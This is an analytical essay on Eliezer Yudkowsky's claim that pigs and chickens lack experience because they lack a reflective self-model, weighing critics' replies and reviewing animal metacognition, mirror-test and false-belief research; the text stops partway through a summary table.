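In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote a Facebook post about pigs, and Brian Tomasik quotes its central passage on his website Reducing Suffering. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to assume, as people tend to, that a pig grunting with satisfaction feels a simpler version of the pleasure a person would feel. On his model, the pig lacks most of "the reflectivity overhead that makes there be someone to experience that pleasure".

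Yudkowsky compares a pig with a simple neural network, a program that learns by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, when it makes an error. Few people think the adjustment hurts, because they don't imagine anyone inside the network who could feel it. But he says people do imagine an "inner listener" in the pig who notices its pleasure. He thinks creating such a listener probably requires things like the ability to reflect on one's own thinking and a big frontal cortex.

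On Yudkowsky's view, the pig's brain can register the food as good without anyone being there to feel it. He thinks pain and pleasure can be very simple, but that feeling them takes a more complex mind, one with a reflective self-model. He says that even something as simple as the network's weight adjustments would feel like something to a mind with such a model.

Yudkowsky is tentative in the 2014 passage, where he writes "probably" and warns that he is using "naive and wrong language for lack of anything better". He was blunter in 2021, when he criticized people who worry that chickens suffer but don't worry about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, and said that neither was sentient. In November 2025 he wrote on Twitter that chickens have no qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the sting of a burn). *On the phenomenological shift known as stream entry*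 (Cube Flipper, 2026) reports that the post went viral and caused a stir. Critics soon pointed out that he had said similar things about newborn babies.

### From talk about experience to an algorithm

The fullest account of Yudkowsky's reasoning comes from Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares was replying to *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness*, a 2021 LessWrong post by a user called Jemist. Rob Bensinger, who also worked at the institute, reprinted the reply in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021). Soares presented it as his own model of what Yudkowsky thinks, so it is secondhand evidence. Together with the pig post, it suggests an argument like this:

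1. People say that they have experiences, and that there is something indescribable about the redness of red. Whatever consciousness turns out to be, these statements are physical events with causes in the brain.
2. Anyone who wants to understand consciousness should therefore look for the cognitive process, or algorithm, that leads people to make such statements.
3. That algorithm depends on a reflective self-model, along with a number of other things.
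4. A mind that runs the algorithm is right to say it has experiences. Without the self-model, there is nobody to have them.
5. A pig has signals that work like pleasure and pain, but it lacks the self-model. So nobody is there to feel them.

Steps 1 and 2 are meant to stop people from starting with a confused concept. Soares compares consciousness with heat. Physicists' concept of heat may differ a good deal from a layperson's, but they did not conclude that nothing is hot. He thinks people can likewise more or less rescue the idea of consciousness once they know what they have been talking about.

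There is also a good argument for step 2. If experiences didn't help cause what people say about them, it would be an enormous coincidence that people describe them accurately. Yudkowsky has used this argument against philosophers who think a physically identical world could lack consciousness. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the argument doesn't apply to many of those philosophers, because they believe consciousness does have effects. But this objection only concerns whom the argument applies to, and the argument still gives theorists a reason to study what people say about their experiences.

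Soares has described how the search for the algorithm behind consciousness might go. A theorist writes down a long list of things people say about consciousness, introspects, and guesses at what the underlying algorithm is doing. Then the theorist asks why the proposed algorithm seems so obviously not conscious. At every stage, the theorist risks hiding the problem instead of solving it. For example, someone might propose that the brain paints an internal picture of the world and that a sensor inside the mind has feelings about the picture, but this would leave the sensor's feelings unexplained.

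Jemist read Yudkowsky as claiming that self-modeling is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Bensinger corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky holds only that it is necessary. Bensinger did not think Yudkowsky had ever described what would be sufficient, or that he necessarily knew. Soares likewise spoke of a long list of things an algorithm has to do to be conscious. He thought the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognizes its own reflection, was a decent proxy for at least one of them.

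The correction makes the view harder to refute with simple counterexamples, since under the corrected view a program isn't conscious merely because it keeps a record of its own activity. Each item on the list is one more thing a pig might lack, but a longer list also makes the view harder to support, because its defenders must show that experience requires every item.

The weakest point is the move from step 3 to step 4. When the factory worker says "my hand hurts", the explanation includes the damaged skin, the processing in her brain that makes the damage matter to her, and the self-model that lets her describe her state. Her statement needs all three, but it doesn't follow that her pain does. A smoke alarm has to detect smoke before it can sound, but the fire was burning before the alarm detected anything. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that the worker's pain begins only when her self-model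 gets involved. Judging from his public statements, his main reason is the neural network, which lacks a self-model and which people believe feels nothing. But the network also lacks a body, a nervous system and almost everything else a pig has, so people may be right that it feels nothing even if the missing self-model isn't the reason.

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why*, Rival Voices illustrates the disagreement with a refrigerator light. Most people think experience is like a light that is always on, and that opening the door just lets them notice it. On Yudkowsky's view, the light is normally off and opening the door turns it on, so people wrongly conclude that it was on all along. Nobody can settle this by introspection, because introspecting is opening the door. Critics therefore can't refute Yudkowsky by replying that experience obviously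 continues when people aren't thinking about it, but he can't use introspection to show that it stops either.

### Sneezes, screams and stick figures

Soares uses an analogy to challenge the natural inference that a pig screams when its tail is cut off because it hurts. Suppose people always silently said "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing, and that for some reason this silent remark was what mattered morally. Someone who saw a dog sneeze might conclude that the dog made the remark too, since dogs and humans sneeze for the same ancestral reasons. But those reasons explain only the sneeze. To find out whether the dog made the remark, one would first need to know why humans make it.

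Soares thinks people make the same mistake about screams. Pigs and humans scream for similar evolutionary reasons, but those reasons alone don't show that pigs have whatever further response makes pain a felt experience in humans. He also warns that people see minds too readily, finding faces in natural objects and imagining rich inner lives for comic-strip stick figures. So he doesn't regard a person's empathy for a pig as important evidence that the pig has experiences.

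Both points count against judging by behavior alone. But the sneeze analogy works only if feeling pain is a separate response that follows the processing of an injury, as the silent remark follows the sneeze. Feeling might instead be part of the process that produces the pig's scream, just as expelling air is part of a dog's sneeze. The analogy explains what Yudkowsky's view implies about screams, but it doesn't support the view.

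The point about stick figures also has limits. People who sympathize with a cartoon know, when asked, that it feels nothing, but they usually still believe on reflection that pigs feel pain. One LessWrong reader, who found Soares's case the most persuasive he had seen against his own veganism, still thought a screaming pig was probably in pain and agreed only that the scream did not prove it.

Sam Rosen made a more specific argument from evolution in one of the exchanges Bensinger collected. He said that pigs have brains much like human brains and need pain just as much to avoid injury. On the opposing view, pain, thirst, hunger and lust all operated unconsciously for millions of years until humans became conscious of them. Rosen asked why humans would have become conscious of these processes but not of their immune systems or their growing bones. He found it simpler to suppose that pigs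 already felt pain and thirst, and that humans only learned to talk about them.

Yudkowsky could reply that the self-model has access to the information people need for decisions, and that nobody has to decide how fast to grow bone. This is a reasonable answer to the puzzle, but it suggests that felt processes differ from unfelt ones in being used to make decisions, and pigs also make decisions about food and danger.

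### Bensinger's less certain version

Bensinger shares some of Yudkowsky's assumptions but is much less certain. His best guess, held with low confidence, is that consciousness evolved in response to language. A monkey that screams when it is hurt or hungry must do so at roughly the right times, or other monkeys will learn to ignore it. But a scream conveys so little that almost anything could be going on inside the monkey. Humans tell one another detailed stories about what they feel, what they did and what they intend to do, and listeners look for holes in those stories. Bensinger thinks this put strong pressure on the human brain to represent itself as a single person with a consistent character, and that there was almost no such pressure before language.

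Nell Watson asked Bensinger whether his hypothesis implied that children who grow up without language cannot feel pain. He said no, because the hypothesis is about evolution. Language may have caused humans to evolve the machinery for consciousness, but a child could develop that machinery without learning to speak.

He also suspects that suffering is more complicated than it seems from the inside. He cites the neuroscientist Barbara Finlay, who has proposed with colleagues that humans evolved to feel more pain than their primate relatives because humans could expect others to help. Her main example is labor pains, which bring a woman help in a dangerous situation even though they don't result from tissue damage.

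Bensinger adds several observations. Hypnosis can relieve pain, and how much people suffer seems to depend on how they interpret what is happening to them. People who remember a sudden, drastic change in their brains, as in near-death experiences, more often report good states than agony. People also rarely report severe pain in dreams, even when they dream of being injured. In what he labels "wild speculation", he reasons that if so many kinds of disruption prevent suffering, then suffering may require a lot of machinery to be working properly, and other species are less likely to have that machinery.

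The evidence is weak. Finlay explicitly did not claim that animals feel no pain. Steven Byrnes commented that people may not dream up hunger or cold either, perhaps because the sleeping body still needs accurate information about its condition. Bensinger agreed that this was a reason to infer less from dreams. Hypnosis shows that complex thoughts can reduce pain in humans, but this does not mean that pain requires complex thoughts.

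Bensinger goes further and questions whether a conscious chicken would have to feel pain. Eli Tyre had argued that if chickens are sentient at all, those on factory farms are definitely in a lot of pain, because pain would be one of the first things animals became conscious of. Bensinger answered that noticing and avoiding damage is a simple task that engineers already know how to automate. He suggested that consciousness might have evolved for something stranger, such as remembering the smell of one's kin, and that a separate, unconscious part of the brain might handle injuries.

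David Manheim found this hard to believe of an evolved brain, because its parts are so interconnected. Bensinger replied that he is unaware of some complicated systems in his own brain, even though they have many connections to the rest of it. Still, he said that if chickens are conscious at all, he would probably bet, without much confidence, that they suffer when injured.

Yudkowsky says that chickens are not sentient, while Bensinger says he is uncertain, both about chickens and about whether GPT-3 might have been. Bensinger wants to hear consciousness broken down into its components before anyone confidently calls a creature conscious, and he agreed with the researcher Jacy Anthis that the same applies to confident claims that a creature is not conscious. His position supports doubt about animal sentience, but the denial requires that most animals feel nothing.

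### How the view compares with academic theories

Rival Voices classifies Yudkowsky's position as a higher-order theory, which is a minority view, and as an unusual version of it. This is roughly right, because Yudkowsky, like Rosenthal and the early Carruthers, thinks that a brain can register a burn without anyone feeling it, and that feeling it depends on how the mind represents itself.

But higher-order theorists apply their requirement to individual mental states, such as the worker's pain, while Yudkowsky's statements mostly concern the subject, the someone who has to exist before anything can feel good or bad. Having a self-model is not enough to make every signal in the brain felt, because a person with blindsight has a complete human self-model and still does not consciously see what is on her blind side. The signal presumably also has to reach the self-model in some way, and once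 Yudkowsky adds that condition, his view looks much more like an ordinary higher-order theory.

Yudkowsky's emphasis on a subject is closer to Dennett's. Tomasik quotes Dennett on the signals that make sleepers shift out of positions that would damage their joints. Dennett doubted that these "pains" matter unless "an enduring, complex subject" suffers from them.

Higher-order theories also differ in how much reflection they require, and Yudkowsky seems to require a lot. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious and can be quite simple. Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that people are conscious only while they are wondering whether they are, which suggests something like deliberate introspection. That would make his view one of the more demanding ones, close to those of Rolls and the Carruthers of 1989. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Eliezer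 Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* partly defended him, noting that it is far from obvious that any animals besides humans are conscious on higher-order views. But the commenter added that philosophers commonly treat this as an objection to those views, which shows how confident most of them are that mammals are conscious.

Rival Voices offers a different diagnosis, that Yudkowsky equates phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness. This can't be quite right if the term is used in Block's sense, since Block thinks many animals have access consciousness. Yudkowsky also requires a creature to reflect on its own mental states. If he thought access was enough, he would have much less reason to deny that pigs have experiences.

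### An algorithm that nobody else can check

Yudkowsky's confidence surprised Jemist most. Soares answered that Yudkowsky claims to know many of the components of an algorithm that would lead a computer running it to say, correctly and for the same reasons that humans do, that it had experiences. Someone who could see how such an algorithm worked could also see what it did not depend on. Soares acknowledged that Yudkowsky has not named the components, but thought that others could still understand why someone with that knowledge would be so sure.

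Yudkowsky may be justified in his confidence, but that gives other people no reason to be sure themselves. A mathematician's colleagues will want to read her proof even if she is right to be confident in it. One LessWrong commenter recalled that Yudkowsky withheld the details because somebody might use them to create a program that suffers as much as possible. That is a serious worry if the algorithm is real, but it doesn't help people decide whether it is. Yudkowsky could presumably test parts of his theory without publishing those details, for instance by predicting which brain injuries would abolish experience while leaving most behavior intact.

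Readers have interpreted the required self-model in incompatible ways. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense*, a later post by Bentham's Bulldog, treats the mirror test as Yudkowsky's criterion, although Soares described it only as a proxy for one component. One LessWrong commenter thought the essential ability was sophisticated social reasoning applied to oneself. Another asked whether the self-model has to include a model of itself, and so on without end, or whether one or two levels would be enough. A researcher looking for the self-model in pigs would need to know which of these is meant.

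Jemist also objected that human brains do many strange and poorly understood things, and that Yudkowsky had picked self-modeling from among them without showing that he had ruled out the rest. The best reply is that the choice isn't arbitrary, because saying "I am in pain" makes a claim about one's own mental state, and the process behind the claim has to represent that state. This explains why self-modeling appears in any account of what people say about experience, but it doesn't rule out that some other process produces the experience itself.

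A commenter on Rival Voices's post defended Yudkowsky by elimination, arguing that if consciousness is computation, very simple computations presumably don't produce it, because otherwise calculators and perhaps even gravel would be conscious. Consciousness must therefore require some special, complex kind of computation. This is plausible, but the candidates the commenter named were recursive processing and global workspace theory. A brain can broadcast information widely without modeling itself, so someone who accepts the argument could still think that pigs are conscious.

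### Reflection in degrees

Tomasik argues that self-models come in so many degrees of sophistication that any cutoff between pigs and humans would be arbitrary. He starts with Yudkowsky's example of a simple neural network. If the network is part of a larger program that tracks how accurate its predictions have been and uses this record to decide how much to bet on the next one, the program has an extremely crude model of itself. Engineers have also built networks that measure their confidence about an example before deciding whether to learn from it. Software that manages a cluster of computers also monitors the machines, labels some as failed and reassigns their work. Tomasik sees no clear line between these programs and human self-reflection.

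The same thing happens if one starts with a human brain, removes everything that self-reflection doesn't require, and then simplifies the self-reflection step by step. This ends with a few lines of code that print the question "Does it feel like something to see red?" and calculate a yes-or-no answer. Few people would call that code conscious, but it is hard to say at which step consciousness disappeared. Tomasik concludes that consciousness comes in degrees, and that self-reflection is one consideration among many.

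Tomasik's examples do not refute the claim that self-modeling is necessary, because the programs may lack other things that consciousness requires. A better reply is that a series of small steps can contain a large change. Bensinger asks whether consciousness is like mass, which even tiny objects have a little of, or like a machine that either works or doesn't. An engine missing a tenth of its parts does not deliver nine-tenths of its power. If consciousness is like the engine, a pig with half a self-model might feel nothing.

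This is possible, but Yudkowsky would have to show that consciousness is like that, and his public statements don't. Soares said that Yudkowsky's confidence would not rest on the abstract argument that a brain either runs an algorithm or doesn't. In the pig post, Yudkowsky says that the pig lacks "most of" the machinery for reflection, so it seems to have some. If experience fades gradually as that machinery gets simpler, the pig has a fainter or poorer version of human pleasure and pain. That would justify giving its burns less weight, but the reciprocity argument requires only that they have some weight.

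LeDoux and Brown reject the idea that merely having a mental state amounts to being aware of it, because then every brain state would be conscious. Tomasik accepts that consequence. He doesn't think consciousness is an objective property, so he thinks we have to decide which processes to care about, and he finds it parochial to care only about those that resemble human reflection. People who believe there is a fact about whether a pig feels pain will not be persuaded by that part of his argument, but they can still agree with him that Yudkowsky has given no reason to draw the line between pigs and humans.

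### The dispute over the 2025 post

After Yudkowsky's post about chickens in November 2025, some people on Twitter concluded that they could ignore his other opinions, including his warnings about AI. Bentham's Bulldog disagreed, because many people with more conventional views share those worries. But he called Yudkowsky's position on animals "completely ridiculous" and argued, among other things, that it fits badly with neuroscience. He wrote that nearly everyone who studies animal consciousness believes that other mammals and birds are conscious, because they behave as if they are.

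Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that Soares's sneeze analogy casts doubt on this very inference. The experts are also not unanimous, since the neuroscientists Rolls, LeDoux and Lau hold demanding theories of consciousness. And people who doubt that animals are conscious may be less likely to specialize in animal consciousness, so agreement within the field may be weaker evidence than it seems.

The objection still has force, because these researchers know far more than most people about how animal brains work, and Yudkowsky's view depends partly on facts about brains. He suggested in 2014 that experience probably requires a big frontal cortex. If so, evidence about what the frontal cortex does in humans and how much of it pigs have bears directly on his conclusion, and he can't dismiss that evidence as mere behavior.

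Cube Flipper objected from personal experience. The post describes three people, including its author, whose ordinary self-directed thinking had stopped, in one case during a meditation retreat. Cube Flipper reports that their experience did not fade when this happened. One person's vision seemed sharper afterward, and another's wider. If self-reflection produced consciousness, one would expect their experience to have faded.

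Three accounts are not much evidence, as Cube Flipper acknowledges, though the post also cites a study of 319 people who reported lasting changes of a similar kind. A larger problem is that people give such reports from memory, so Yudkowsky could say that they became conscious of the episode only when they looked back on it. They may also have lost less self-reflection than it seemed. When another user pressed for a clearer statement, Cube Flipper said that a low-level, self-reflective quality of experience remained after the higher-level thinking had dissolved. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's view if experience requires only the low-level kind of self-reflection. But the simpler the self-reflection that experience requires, the more likely pigs and chickens are to have it too.

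## Whether animals represent their own mental states

If the theory premise is true, a burn hurts only a creature that can represent its own mental states. Pigs and chickens then feel nothing only if they lack this ability, as the animal premise claims. Researchers have looked for it by testing whether animals can tell when they are likely to make a mistake, recognize themselves in mirrors, and keep track of what others know.

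Tests of the first kind are the most relevant to the premise. Psychologists call it metacognition when people monitor their own minds, as they do when they feel unsure of an answer or decide that they know a chapter well enough to stop studying. Human subjects can say how sure they are, but animals can't, so experimenters mix easy and hard trials and give the animal a way to skip a trial. An animal that can tell when it is about to fail should skip the hard ones.

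### Skipping the hard trials

J. David Smith and colleagues first tried this in 1995 with a bottlenose dolphin named Natua. He had to make one response to a 2,100-hertz tone and another to any lower tone, but he could also skip to an easier trial. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, report that Natua skipped most often when the tone was about 14 hertz (an eighth of a semitone) too low. Around that point, his answers were no better than chance. He also behaved as if unsure, slowing down and wavering on hard trials, while on easy ones he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics.

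Natua may not have known anything about his own hearing, though. Tones near his limit mostly brought him a timeout instead of food, so he might have come to dislike them and learned that skipping made them go away. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, reply that probably no animal's hearing is sharp enough to recognize those tones as a separate kind of sound. If Natua could have recognized them, they wouldn't have been hard for him.

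A 1997 experiment made this kind of learning less likely. Two rhesus monkeys saw a pair of boxes filled with lit dots and had to judge whether the dots were equally dense. The difficulty of a trial depended on how the boxes compared, so no particular picture marked a trial as hard. The monkeys still skipped the hardest comparisons, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six humans.

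### One trial of a memory test

The best-known experiment, by Robert Hampton in 2001, tested whether rhesus macaques know when they remember something. *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* (Shea and Heyes, 2009) describes a typical trial. The monkey sees one of four pictures on a screen, which then goes blank for between 12.5 and 200 seconds. Then two symbols usually appear. If the monkey touches one of them, all four pictures come up, and it earns a peanut for choosing the one it saw. If it touches the other, it skips the test and gets a pellet of ordinary monkey food, which it likes less.

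The monkey skipped more tests after longer delays. But it could have done this without consulting its memory, just by learning that tests tend to go badly after a long wait.

To find out, Hampton made the monkeys take the test on about a third of the trials. Suppose that after a long delay a monkey still remembers the picture half the time, and otherwise guesses correctly one time in four. If it has to take every test, it will get about 62% right. If it skips some tests because the wait was long, it will still get about 62% of the rest right, since it skips regardless of whether it remembers the picture. But if it skips because it has forgotten, it will get nearly all of the remaining tests right.

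Hampton's results looked like those of the last monkey. Accuracy fell as the delay grew when the monkey had to take the test, but stayed high when it chose to. In another version, Hampton sometimes showed no picture before the delay. The monkeys skipped those tests far more often than tests with a picture and an equally long delay.

To choose the right picture, the monkey only had to remember it. But it had to decide whether to take the test before the four pictures appeared, so something in its brain must have been sensitive to whether the memory was still there. Shea and Heyes wanted to see the full result in more than one monkey, and later experiments have found similar patterns. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, for example, monkeys had to remember which of two images had come first. They avoided the harder tests and did better on tests they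 chose than on tests they had to take.

### Being uncertain and knowing it

Peter Carruthers thinks an animal could do all this without representing its own mind. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), he and Williams argue that the animal may only be judging how risky each option is, or reacting to a feeling such as anxiety. In the anxiety explanation, the test makes the monkey anxious when its memory is weak, so it takes the safe pellet. The monkey is uncertain but doesn't have to know that it is, just as a hungry dog can eat without thinking about its hunger.

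Jonathon Crystal, who studies memory in rats, gives a more formal version of this worry in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019), using a mathematical model that Smith's own team published in 2008. In the model, skipping always has the same modest pull, the pull of taking the test grows with the strength of the memory, and the animal does whichever pulls harder. More memories fade as the delay grows, so the model skips more tests. It does well on the tests it takes because those are the ones it still remembers. Crystal says this accounts for Hampton's results, including the trials without a picture.

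Smith and colleagues call such models "psychologically empty" because the models would also fit the answers of a person who clearly knew she had forgotten. This point seems right to me, though limited.

 

If the model fits both people who know they have forgotten and systems that have no such knowledge, its fit to monkeys doesn't show which group monkeys belong to. So Crystal has given a good reason not to treat the behavior as proof of metacognition, but the premise about animals needs evidence that they lack it, and the model doesn't provide any.

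Many psychologists nevertheless prefer the simpler explanation because of Morgan's Canon, a rule from the 1890s against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behavior. Gennaro cites the counterargument that it is also simpler to explain similar behavior in humans and animals by similar mechanisms. Neither principle can replace an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results.

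### Attempts to rule out the simpler explanations

Smith's team withheld feedback until monkeys had finished a whole block of trials, then gave them all their rewards first and all their timeouts afterward, so they couldn't connect a reward with a particular picture. One of the two monkeys still skipped trials sensibly. It skipped equally often at two levels of difficulty, even though it got 95% of the trials it attempted right at one level and 24% at the other, so it wasn't just avoiding whatever had earned few rewards. Crystal answers that the 2008 model can produce results like these too.

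Other researchers had monkeys bet on their answers to a memory test. After answering, a monkey could choose either a small guaranteed reward or a gamble that brought a large gain if its answer was right and a large loss if it was wrong. Monkeys generally gambled after correct answers and chose the guaranteed reward after mistakes. Shea and Heyes point out that a monkey could do this by noticing how long it had taken to answer, which an onlooker could see just as well.

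Brain experiments make that explanation less likely. According to Subias and colleagues, disrupting parts of a monkey's frontal cortex can impair its confidence judgments while leaving its memory or perception intact. In one experiment, the monkeys relied on their response times only when this area was not working properly, so they normally seem to use something else. Monkeys are also prone to misplaced confidence. When experimenters changed the contrast of the pictures, the monkeys' confidence changed but their accuracy did not.

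These results suggest that one process stores the memory and another estimates how reliable it is. They count against the simplest models, in which the strength of the memory directly determines both the answer and the decision to skip. They are less of a problem for Carruthers, who can say that the second process estimates risk without the monkey having any thought about its memory.

In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) tested whether monkeys can predict their own performance. Four macaques chose between two tasks, both of which involved judging whether most of the dots in a moving cloud were going left or right. One task varied in difficulty but always gave a reward for a correct answer. The other was always easy but gave a reward only some of the time, and the number of dots showed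 how likely the reward was. To choose well, a monkey had to compare its chance of answering correctly on the first task with its chance of being rewarded on the second. The dots moved in a different direction during the choice than during the task itself, so the monkeys couldn't work out the answer in advance.

All four monkeys chose the harder task more often when it was the better bet, though one accounted for its difficulty correctly only when the dots were easier to read. Two areas of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex tracked the two probabilities. A skeptic can say that the monkeys learned to avoid messy-looking dots, since the difficulty was visible on the screen. Even so, the experiment tested more than whether monkeys react to a feeling of uncertainty during a task, because they chose before they attempted it.

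Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive" and that some of this metacognition appears to depend on introspection. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes. They distinguish procedural metacognition, which consists of feelings such as confidence, from declarative metacognition, which requires concepts of mental states. The evidence for macaques mostly concerns the procedural kind. That may be enough for a theory on which consciousness requires only an inner monitor, but not for the theory Carruthers held in 2000. Monkeys' metacognition may also be task-specific, so a monkey that monitors its memory does not necessarily monitor its pain.

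### Rats that declined a test

Rats, like primates, sometimes skip hard trials. In 2007 Allison Foote and Crystal played rats a noise lasting between two and eight seconds, which the rats had to classify as short or long by pressing a lever. A correct answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials, a rat could decline the test before the levers appeared by poking its nose into a hole, and receive three pellets. The three rats whose results Crystal shows declined more often when the noise was close to the middle of the range. They also classified those difficult noises less accurately when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

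Shea and Heyes found two flaws in the design. On forced trials, the hole for declining was unlit but still there, and rats may have made more mistakes because they poked their noses into it anyway. The levers also never changed places, so a rat might have based its decision on where its body already was. The blog post *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022) offers another explanation, that the rats learned a third category of "medium" noises, for which the right response was to decline. On this account, rats that couldn't decline had to pick a lever at random.

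This explanation fits the rats better than it fits Natua, because a middling noise is easier to recognize as a category than a tone an eighth of a semitone too low. There is also reason to doubt that it applies to macaques. Capuchin monkeys readily learned to use a response meaning "intermediate", but they rarely used one meaning "uncertain", even when mistakes brought penalties. Macaques do use the uncertain response, so they probably don't treat it as just another category.

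Foote and Crystal later gave eight rats the chance to hear a noise again before answering. Some results fit metacognition and others did not, and they concluded that their earlier finding was in doubt. Other rat studies also conflict. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often when a task required information that they could get only that way. But four rats tested in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* showed no such ability. That paper notes that early pigeon studies also failed, while later ones with different tasks succeeded.

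### Apes that check before choosing

Experimenters have mostly tested great apes with a more natural task. They hide food in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view of the ape and sometimes behind a screen. The ape can bend down and look through the tubes before it chooses. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all look more often when they haven't seen where the food went.

An ape might look into the tubes because it searches until it sees food, without knowing that it lacks information. But apes also look less when they can hear which tube the food is rattling in, and when looking takes more effort, they cut back mainly on unnecessary looks. Carruthers could attribute the remaining looks to curiosity, which would make an ape search without representing its own ignorance. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* suggests testing whether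 animals search for the specific information they are missing, since a merely curious animal could look anywhere.

In another experiment, chimpanzees took a memory test on a computer and had to walk to a different place quickly enough to collect any reward. Before receiving any feedback, they set off more often after correct answers than after mistakes. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, found that three chimpanzees' hands wavered more between the options on a touch screen when the choice was harder. The wavering shows that the chimpanzees were uncertain, but not that they knew they were uncertain.

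### What a mirror can show

In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on a part of an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches or tries to remove the mark only when a mirror is present. Chimpanzees were the first animals to pass. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* argues that associative learning cannot easily explain why animals pass, because they go straight to the mark without training or trial and error.

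An animal that passes the mirror test has worked out that the body in the mirror is its own. This requires some representation of its body, but not obviously of its mental states. A chimpanzee could know that there is paint on its forehead without thinking about what it sees or feels. So the test is weaker evidence against the animal premise than it first appears. It is stronger evidence if the required self-model begins with a sense of one's own body, as Gennaro's crude concept of self would allow.

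The list of animals that pass the mirror test is also surprising. In 2008 Helmut Prior and colleagues put colored stickers on the throats of five magpies, and two of the birds tried to remove the stickers when they could see themselves in a mirror. A later team tried to repeat the experiment with other magpies and found no evidence of self-recognition.

Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, have done better in mirror tests. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four wrasse scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark there in a mirror. In a follow-up, all 14 new fish did the same. Critics had suggested that the fish might have felt the mark, which the researchers injected under the skin, but marked fish didn't scrape without a mirror. They also didn't scrape after seeing another fish with the same mark.

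Rhesus macaques do well on tests of metacognition but usually fail the mirror test unless they have had special training. The two kinds of test therefore seem to measure different abilities, and anyone who claims that experience requires "self-awareness" should say which ability they mean.

### Why an animal might fail

An animal can have a self-model and still fail the mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark. Cleaner wrasse ignored blue and green marks, perhaps because only the brown ones looked like parasites. An animal may also fail because it avoids looking at a face it takes for a rival's, or because it hasn't had enough time to learn how mirrors work.

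Sight may also be the wrong sense to test. Dogs generally fail the mirror test, but they rely heavily on smell. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz found that dogs spent longer sniffing their own scent when she had added another smell to it. They may have noticed something odd about themselves, or they may only have been responding to a new mixture.

Even the results of a mirror test can be hard to interpret. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* describes wasps that touched the mirror more when they had a visible mark on their faces, but did not groom the mark. They may have thought they were looking at an unfamiliar wasp.

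### Pigs and roosters

Researchers have done a few mirror experiments with farmed animals. In 2009 Donald Broom and colleagues let pigs get used to a mirror for five hours, then put each one in a pen where a bowl of food was hidden behind a barrier and visible only in the mirror. Seven of eight pigs turned away from the mirror and walked around the barrier to the food, taking 23 seconds on average. Pigs that had never seen a mirror before looked for the food behind the mirror.

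This shows at most that the pigs understood where reflected objects were. A driver who checks her rearview mirror learns where another car is without looking at herself, and the pigs may have used the mirror in the same way. Another team later failed to reproduce the result, so even that is uncertain.

When a rooster sees a bird of prey, it often warns nearby chickens, but it tends to stay silent if it is alone, since calling might draw attention to itself. In 2023 Sonja Hillemacher and colleagues based a test on this behavior, projecting the image of a flying hawk above 58 roosters. The birds gave 77 alarm calls when they could see another rooster, 17 when they were alone, and 25 when they were in front of a mirror.

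The roosters did not treat their reflections like other roosters. They may have recognized themselves, or they may have found the reflection strange because it copied their movements. The roosters failed the usual mark test. If they did recognize themselves in front of the hawk, the mark test missed an ability they had. If they didn't, neither test provides much evidence about whether roosters have a self-model.

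### Knowing what others believe

An animal that understood that others have beliefs would have at least some of the concepts it needs to think about its own mind. This matters most for Carruthers's earlier theory, which requires such concepts, and less for theories that require only an inner monitor, because an animal might monitor its own memory without thinking about what others remember.

The main test uses false beliefs. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed great apes videos in which a person saw an object being hidden and then left. While the person was gone, someone else removed the object. When the person returned, the apes tended to look toward the place where the person would wrongly expect to find it.

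Apes might succeed at this without any concept of belief if they have learned that people search where they last saw something. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed such "submentalizing" explanations for a range of social behavior. *Submetacognition* (2026) gives her example of a low-ranking ape that leads a dominant one to poorer food. The low-ranking ape could do this without representing what the dominant ape thinks.

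Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations in 2019. Some apes learned that a barrier blocked their view, while others learned that an identical-looking barrier was see-through. Both groups then watched the same video of a person standing behind the barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had been unable to see through the barrier expected the person to search in the wrong place. A rule about visible behavior cannot easily explain this difference, because both groups saw the same behavior. The apes seem to have used their own experience of not seeing to work out what someone else could see.

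In a 2025 study, Luke Townrow and Krupenye had three bonobos watch someone hide a treat under a cup. A human partner, who would give them the treat if he found it, only sometimes saw where it went. The bonobos pointed to the cup sooner and more often when he had not seen it hidden. They evidently kept track of what he knew, or at least of what he had been able to see.

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* notes that comparative psychologists still have not broadly agreed on whether animals understand others' minds. But the evidence that chimpanzees think about mental states is better now than it was in 2005, when Carruthers's verdict depended on it.

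### Which animals have the best evidence

The table ranks animals by the strength of the evidence that they represent their own mental states. If experience does not require this ability, the ranking does not show how likely they are to feel pain.

| Evidence | Animals | Main results | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Great apes | Success on several kinds of metacognition test, some mirror tests and false-belief tests | Curiosity or learned rules might explain some of the results |
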